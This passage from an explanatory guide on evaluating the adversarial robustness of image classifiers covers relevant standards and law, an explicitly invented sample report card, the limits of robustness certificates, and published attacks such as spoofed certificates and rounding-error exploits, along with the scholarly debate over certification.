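Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more relevant to many applications, because users can often accept a small risk. That is reasonable for camera noise or transmission errors, where no attacker picks the worst case. They also found that adversarial training improves both measures, while training on noise leaves the network defenceless against attacks. A report may list the noise score separately, but never as a substitute for accuracy under attack.

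### What standards and law ask for

The main international standards for this work are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, including the verifiers used for certificates. A draft of part 3 by ISO/IEC adds statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of conditions but prove less. IEEE 3129-2023 is specific to image recognition services and describes tests and indicators for both ordinary image corruption and adversarial attacks. The published summaries of these standards describe assessment methods but mention no required budget or score.

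The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, which it updated in 2025. It gives evaluators shared names for attacks, sorted by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Adversarial examples fall under "evasion". The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no numeric levels.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a norm, budget or pass mark, but as Siedel and colleagues note, the Act encourages the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these properties.

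The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this article from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates. Whichever dates apply, developers have to choose and justify their own levels.

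### A sample report card

The classifier below and all its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | CIFAR-10 network, version 1.3, which abstains if its two highest scores are too close |
| Images | 1,000, drawn at random from the test set |
| Unaltered images | 79.0% correct, 1.5% abstained, 19.5% wrong |
| Counting rule | An abstention is an error |
| L-infinity and L2 attacks | AutoAttack, then a minimum-norm ensemble with 12,000 queries per image |
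| Pixel attacks | All extreme colours at one pixel; at larger budgets sparse-AutoAttack, two GRS runs of 10,000 steps, and patches |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, 400 seconds per image and budget |
| Compute (one A100) | 21 hours for attacks, 58 hours for certificates |
| Pass marks, set in advance | 65% certified at 2/255; 45% under attack at 5 pixels |
| Median smallest L-infinity change | 4.5/255 |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 98.9% of draws leave a correct prediction correct |

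In the next table, "abstained only" means that the attacks made the classifier abstain but never made it give a wrong label. "Open" means neither broken nor certified.

| Budget | Correct under attack | Abstained only | Certified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 74.0% | 1.9% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
| 2/255 | 68.4% | 2.2% | 65.1% | 3.3% |
| 4/255 | 54.1% | 2.4% | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| 8/255 | 26.2% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 23.1% |
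| L2 of 0.5 | 46.8% | 2.3% | not attempted | 46.8% |
| 1 pixel | 69.8% | 2.0% | not attempted | 69.8% |
| 5 pixels | 38.1% | 2.6% | not attempted | 38.1% |
| 10 pixels | 20.4% | 2.1% | not attempted | 20.4% |
| 20 pixels | 6.2% | 1.2% | not attempted | 6.2% |
| Either 2/255 or 5 pixels | 36.9% | 2.5% | not attempted | 36.9% |

Clean accuracy on the 1,000 images is 79.0%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Abstentions count as errors, so an attack that forces an abstention must count as a success, and the verifier must prove that the classifier neither changes its label nor abstains.

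**1/255.** True robust accuracy on these images lies between 72.5% and 74.0%. Better attacks could break at most 15 more images.

At 2/255, the classifier meets its first pass mark, since 65.1% of the images have a proof. The 95% range for new images is 62.1% to 68.1%, so the result does not establish that the classifier would meet the mark on images in general. Even the full test set might not settle this, because the score is so close to the mark.

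The range widens to 14 points at 4/255 and 23 points at 8/255. Across the four L-infinity budgets, the verifier left 418 cases undecided, which at 400 seconds each would account for 46 of its 58 hours. At 4/255, no attack produced a wrong label on the 2.4% of images counted as abstentions, so someone who passes abstained images to a human could add that 2.4% to the 54.1%.

At an L2 budget of 0.5, the 46.8% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The right entry for the certificate is "not attempted", because 0% would mean that a verifier was run and certified no images.

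**Pixels.** The classifier scores 38.1%, below the 45% required for its second pass mark. Sampling error is about three points, too little to explain the gap. Better attacks could only lower the score, so even a score above 45% would have been only a provisional pass.

The union score, which lets the attacker use either budget, is 36.9%. This is just below the five-pixel score, so the five-pixel attack also succeeds on most of the images that the 2/255 attack succeeds on.

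Half the images withstand changes of up to 4.5/255, which is consistent with accuracy under attack falling from 54.1% at 4/255 to 26.2% at 8/255. A median of 9/255 would have suggested a mistake in the card, because accuracy is already below 50% at 8/255. The 98.9% accuracy under noise applies to faulty cameras, whereas accuracy under attack at the same budget is 26.2%.

The reported grade is 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 38.1% accuracy under attack at 5 pixels, measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier fails the pixel requirement.

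## What a certificate guarantees and what it leaves open

The certified accuracy of 65.1% on the sample card counts 651 separate proofs, one for each certified image, and each proof supports only a narrow claim. For randomized smoothing, with the figures from the earlier worked example, the full claim is:

The classifier labels an image by taking a majority vote of network version 1.3 over noisy copies of it (σ = 0.25). It labels image 812 "cat" and gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of 0.58 of image 812. The procedure used to establish this guarantee has at most a 0.1% probability of producing a false one.

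A certificate applies to one set of weights and one noise level σ. If the developer retrains the network, compresses its weights or changes σ, the resulting classifier needs new certificates. The theory also assumes that the network treats each call independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, describe a network that returns one class for its first million calls and another class from then on. Certificates computed from the first million calls would not hold for later ones.

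The certificate covers only image 812. Another photograph of the same cat almost always lies outside the certified distance, because a difference of three steps on the 0 to 255 scale in every channel value of a CIFAR-10 image is enough to exceed it.

The claim also leaves open whether "cat" is correct. If the image shows a dog, the certificate is still valid, and it guarantees that no small change to the image will correct the mistake.

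### From test images to inputs in use

Certified accuracy excludes certified mistakes because the evaluator has labels for the test images and counts only correct predictions. A deployed system has no labels, so it cannot exclude these mistakes, and someone may have altered an image before it arrives.

Mangal and colleagues give three conditions under which certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack: the original inputs come from the same source as the test images, the attacker stays within the budget, and no change within the budget alters the true label. If the inputs come from a different camera or country, individual certificates remain valid, but the certified accuracy measured on the test images may not.

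Cullen and colleagues are more sceptical. Their first theorem is that both correct and incorrect predictions can have certificates, so a certificate's existence alone does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. With σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.17, though the classifier would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

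The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, as Cullen and colleagues partly acknowledge. It matters because papers often describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes a clean, correctly classified image. If the image is already adversarial, the nearest image with a different label may be the original photograph.

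Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is the absence of a certificate. Even that absence is hard to interpret, because an incomplete verifier can fail to certify a clean, robust image.

A system can use certificates to block attacks within the budget. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that rejects every input it cannot certify at budget ε. Suppose an attacker changes an image by at most ε and the classifier certifies the altered image. Every image within ε of the altered one then gets the same label, including the original, so the attack has not changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this argument for attackers who are known to stay within the budget.

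The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered images and has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 72/255. Suppose it rejects every image it cannot certify at half that radius, 36/255. An attacker with a budget of 36/255 can reduce an image's certified radius by at most that amount, so at least 68.6% of images still pass with the correct label. At most 7.3% pass with a wrong label, because only images that the network already misclassified can do so. The attacker may be able to make the system reject the remaining 24.1%. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful.

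The robustness check has to run on every input, which in most applications rules out slow verifiers and smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies. Mangal and colleagues therefore favour Lipschitz networks, which need only a single pass.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who ignores the budget can make a classifier assign a wrong label and issue a certificate for it. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, call this a spoofed certificate. Their Shadow Attack replaces the limit on the size of the change with three penalties, which keep the change smooth, keep its average in each colour channel small, and make the red, green and blue values change together. The altered image looks natural, with slightly different shading, although the change is large under any of the usual norms.

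The attack spoofs a randomized smoothing certificate by searching for a change to the image that makes the base classifier give the same wrong label to as many of 400 noisy copies as possible. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled an image of a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. The table compares average certified radii for natural and attacked images.

| Images | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
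|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images had larger certified radii on average than clean ones in every setting, but this is not true in the last two rows. The ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes, and trying more might have produced larger radii. On CIFAR-10, a system that treated small radii as a warning sign would have accepted attacked images more readily than clean ones.

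The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, nine small CIFAR-10 networks gave a certified wrong label to an average of 33% of the attacked images and a certified correct label to only 28% of natural images. The paper's reported success rates at 2/255 are inconsistent, at about 46% in the table and roughly 15% in the text.

Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that the classifier gives images close to the attacked image the same wrong label. The guarantee is not evidence that the label is right.

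### Changes outside the budget

Ordinary changes to a scene can be far larger than any certified radius. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 0.1 produces a change with an L2 size of 39, while smoothing certifies few ImageNet photographs beyond a radius of 3. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) changed the brightness of ImageNet photographs by up to 40% in either direction, choosing the changes at random rather than searching for damaging ones, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 21.8%.

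Physical attacks also fall outside the usual budgets. Mangal and colleagues cite patches that made a classifier misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and printed eyeglasses that fooled face recognition. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph changes about 2,500 pixels, while randomized ablation's median certified radius on ImageNet is 16 pixels.

An attacker can also get around a certificate by switching norms, since one kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover is enough. Cullen and colleagues point out in their second theorem that an L2 certificate covers only much smaller changes under L-infinity.

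### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

Smoothing can also certify a classifier against changes such as brightness shifts if the random noise takes the same form as the attack. Li and colleagues randomly transform the image many times in this way and take the base classifier's most common prediction.

Brightness is the easiest case. Adding a to every value and then adding b is the same as adding a + b once. If the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the attacker's shift simply moves the centre of that distribution, and the earlier smoothing proof applies with one dimension instead of thousands. With σ = 0.2 and 99% of the vote, the certificate covers every uniform shift up to

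0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47,

provided that the program does not cut values off at black and white between the two shifts. On a 224 × 224 photograph, such a shift has an L2 size of 182. The certificate can reach that far because it covers changes along only one line through image space.

Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice equals applying it once with a different setting. Gaussian blur qualifies, because two blurs combine into one stronger blur. The strength of a blur cannot be negative, and they get better certificates by drawing the random strengths from an exponential distribution instead of a normal one.

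Rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30 once, because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid points and the program has to blend neighbouring values. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles, compute an upper bound on how far any intermediate rotation can be from the nearest sample, and require certificates large enough to cover that distance. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

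These certificates remain a partial answer because each one covers only a named transformation or combination of transformations within a stated range, so a certificate for rotation does not cover a sticker. Mangal and colleagues doubt that any list of transformations could be complete, since nobody can write down exactly which images mean the same thing to people. Using a second network to judge similarity would not solve this, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

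### When the true label changes inside the budget

If the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a certificate for the original image proves that the classifier will mislabel the altered one.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a published MNIST network, with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, often kept an image's original label when alterations had changed the label people gave it. On 100 digits altered by their program within that budget, the network kept the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for the altered images on only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%, about what guessing would achieve.

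The proof behind the 87% is correct, but the budget of 0.4 is too large. The hand edits changed the digit in 88% of cases, so a classifier that matched human judgement could have a valid certificate at this budget on only about 12% of digits, and a certified accuracy above that is a sign of a worse classifier.

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the test set contains nothing like the altered images. A network can therefore rely on features that persist through large changes but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Training with small rotations and shifts made networks agree with people more often on the altered digits, but networks trained to be robust at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

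The experiment also weakens the case for applying the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which extends certified accuracy to attacked inputs. They support its assumptions with evidence that differently labelled images in standard datasets lie far apart. But the theorem also requires that people would keep the same label for every image within the budget, including images outside the dataset, and distances between images in the dataset cannot establish this.

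The budgets certified on photographs are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an L2 size of 19, several times the largest radii that smoothing usually certifies. Changes that make the label wrong without exceeding the budget are a more realistic concern for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where they may affect about a tenth of attacked images.

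### A theorem on the limits of robustness

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit for every possible classifier. Take all images with n × n pixels and h colour channels, and any class that contains at least one image but no more than half of them. For every c > 0, the share of that class that withstands all changes to

2 + c · n · √h

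channel values is less than 2 · exp(−2c²).

With c = 1.63, the share is less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, where n = 32 and h = 3, fewer than one image in a hundred therefore withstands every change to 92 of its 3,072 channel values. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the corresponding number of values is about 630 out of 150,528, so the fraction that must change falls as the image gets larger.

The proof treats images as points in a network and links any two that differ in one channel value. By a known result, any fairly small set of points grows quickly as you add its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If many images in a class were more than 92 steps from its edge, then those images and everything within 92 steps of them would form a set larger than the class. That is impossible, because the whole set would lie inside the class. So nearly all the images in a class are within 92 steps of its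 edge.

The theorem leaves room for certified robustness on photographs, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It counts every possible image equally, and almost all possible images look like television static. Photographs are such a tiny share of the total that a classifier could be robust on every one of them without violating the theorem. One class may also be exempt from the limit if it fills more than half of the space of possible images.

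A second theorem in the paper limits robustness for 8-bit CIFAR-10 images at an L2 perturbation size of about 3.7, more than seven times the usual budget of 0.5. Under L-infinity, the limit approaches 1, the full range from black to white, so it does not restrict results at 8/255.

Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem applies to people too. A thin line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph changes few pixels but clearly adds a parachute. A good classifier should respond to such a change, so some of the sensitivity the theorem requires is desirable.

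### Rounding errors and different machines

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 64-bit format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how many images they process at once.

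In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this effect to hide a switch in an MNIST network. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. Each of the eight verifiers in the study, including β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, failed to detect at least one such switch.

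These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and the experiment gives no reason to expect such extreme behaviour from an honestly trained one. The possibility matters when an evaluator certifies a network from a supplier who might cheat. The proof then has to match the deployed system's numerical precision and order of operations, which is practical only if that system always performs its calculations in the same way.

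The problem is milder for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) moved each image almost to the edge of its certified radius, toward the nearest other class, and then tried tiny variations to find one within the radius that the network classified differently. On an unmodified MNIST network, this succeeded for up to 15% of images when ordinary software measured the size of the change. The success rate was lower but not zero when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size instead.

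Many of these changes fall inside the radius by a margin that shows up only around the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker who has to submit 8-bit files cannot make such fine adjustments, so the practical danger for image systems is small. A sound certificate should still allow for rounding. Jin and colleagues found attacks that succeeded even after they had reduced the radius by 0.1, so subtracting a fixed safety margin is not always enough. They instead use interval arithmetic that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

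Rounding errors can also invalidate randomized smoothing certificates. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that subtracts a stored number a from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the input. Because of rounding, the check succeeds for practically every noisy copy of a but for only 46% of noisy copies of zero. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, but the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at zero, which is 0.82 away.

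They extended the trick to whole images and proved that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use this trick to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance. Evaluators have little reason not to use the corrected procedure, since it takes almost no extra time on 8-bit images and gave nearly the same certificates as before on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

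### Preprocessing and repeated queries

A verifier usually starts from the numbers that enter the network, but an attacker changes the photograph before the software resizes and rescales it. If the software divides every value by 0.25, for example, a radius of 0.5 measured afterwards covers only 0.125 in the original image. Some resizing methods sharpen edges and can enlarge a change, so a certificate at 2/255 for the resized image may not cover every change of 2/255 to the photograph. The evaluator should either include these steps in the proof or reduce the certified radius to account for a proven bound on how much they can enlarge a change.

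When certificates are based on sampling, the chance of a false one also grows with the number issued. At an error rate of 0.1% per certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate among 1,000 images can be as high as 63%. An attacker may submit the same image repeatedly until the random votes produce a false certificate, and the chance of this happening within 3,000 attempts can be up to 95%.

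Lowering the error rate to one in 100 million keeps the chance of any false certificate among a million below 1% and reduces the certified radius only slightly.

### The dispute over certification

Cullen and colleagues fear that current certification may amount to "security theater". The word "guarantee" may lead users to expect protection against every kind of manipulation, and developers who believe this may neglect other defences. This objection is stronger for labels such as "1-pixel-safe", which were not supported by any proof.

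Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper by much the same team, presents an attack that uses certified radii to rule out regions that cannot contain an adversarial example. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the image by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

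This advice protects a system only from outsiders, because anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates. This attack cannot succeed inside a valid certified radius, and evaluators can use the attack to better estimate the smallest successful change.

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is worthwhile because it ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. A correctly computed certified accuracy could not have been downgraded as the MeanSparse results were. Mangal and colleagues consider resistance to small changes under a norm a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, not complete protection. They also argue that accuracy, robustness and certification need not conflict. If images with different labels are at least 2ε apart, there is a classifier that is accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound, although they concede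 that training may not find it.

The two papers differ more over how to use the mathematics than over the mathematics itself. In both, a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant within the certified budget, and neither presents it as proof that the label is correct.

Cullen and colleagues offer no evidence that users of certified classifiers misunderstand the certificates or drop other precautions. They cite studies of how people understand privacy guarantees and call for similar work on certificates. They also do not show that an uncertified classifier would be safer, and rotations, patches and the Shadow Attack threaten it too. They answer the objection that some protection is better than none by saying that certificates may breed complacency, but this claim about behaviour also needs measuring.

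The argument of Mangal and colleagues assumes that the attacker respects the budget, but a real attacker has no reason to. The cycle of attack and defence continues for changes outside the budget, and the attacks on rounding show that it can continue inside the budget too until the code is sound. Even if robustness is a minimum requirement, someone still has to decide how large the budget should be, and the MNIST network certified at 0.4 shows the harm in setting it too high. Mangal and colleagues also note that few practitioners use certified defences, and that researchers have barely studied whether a more robust classifier makes the system around it safer.
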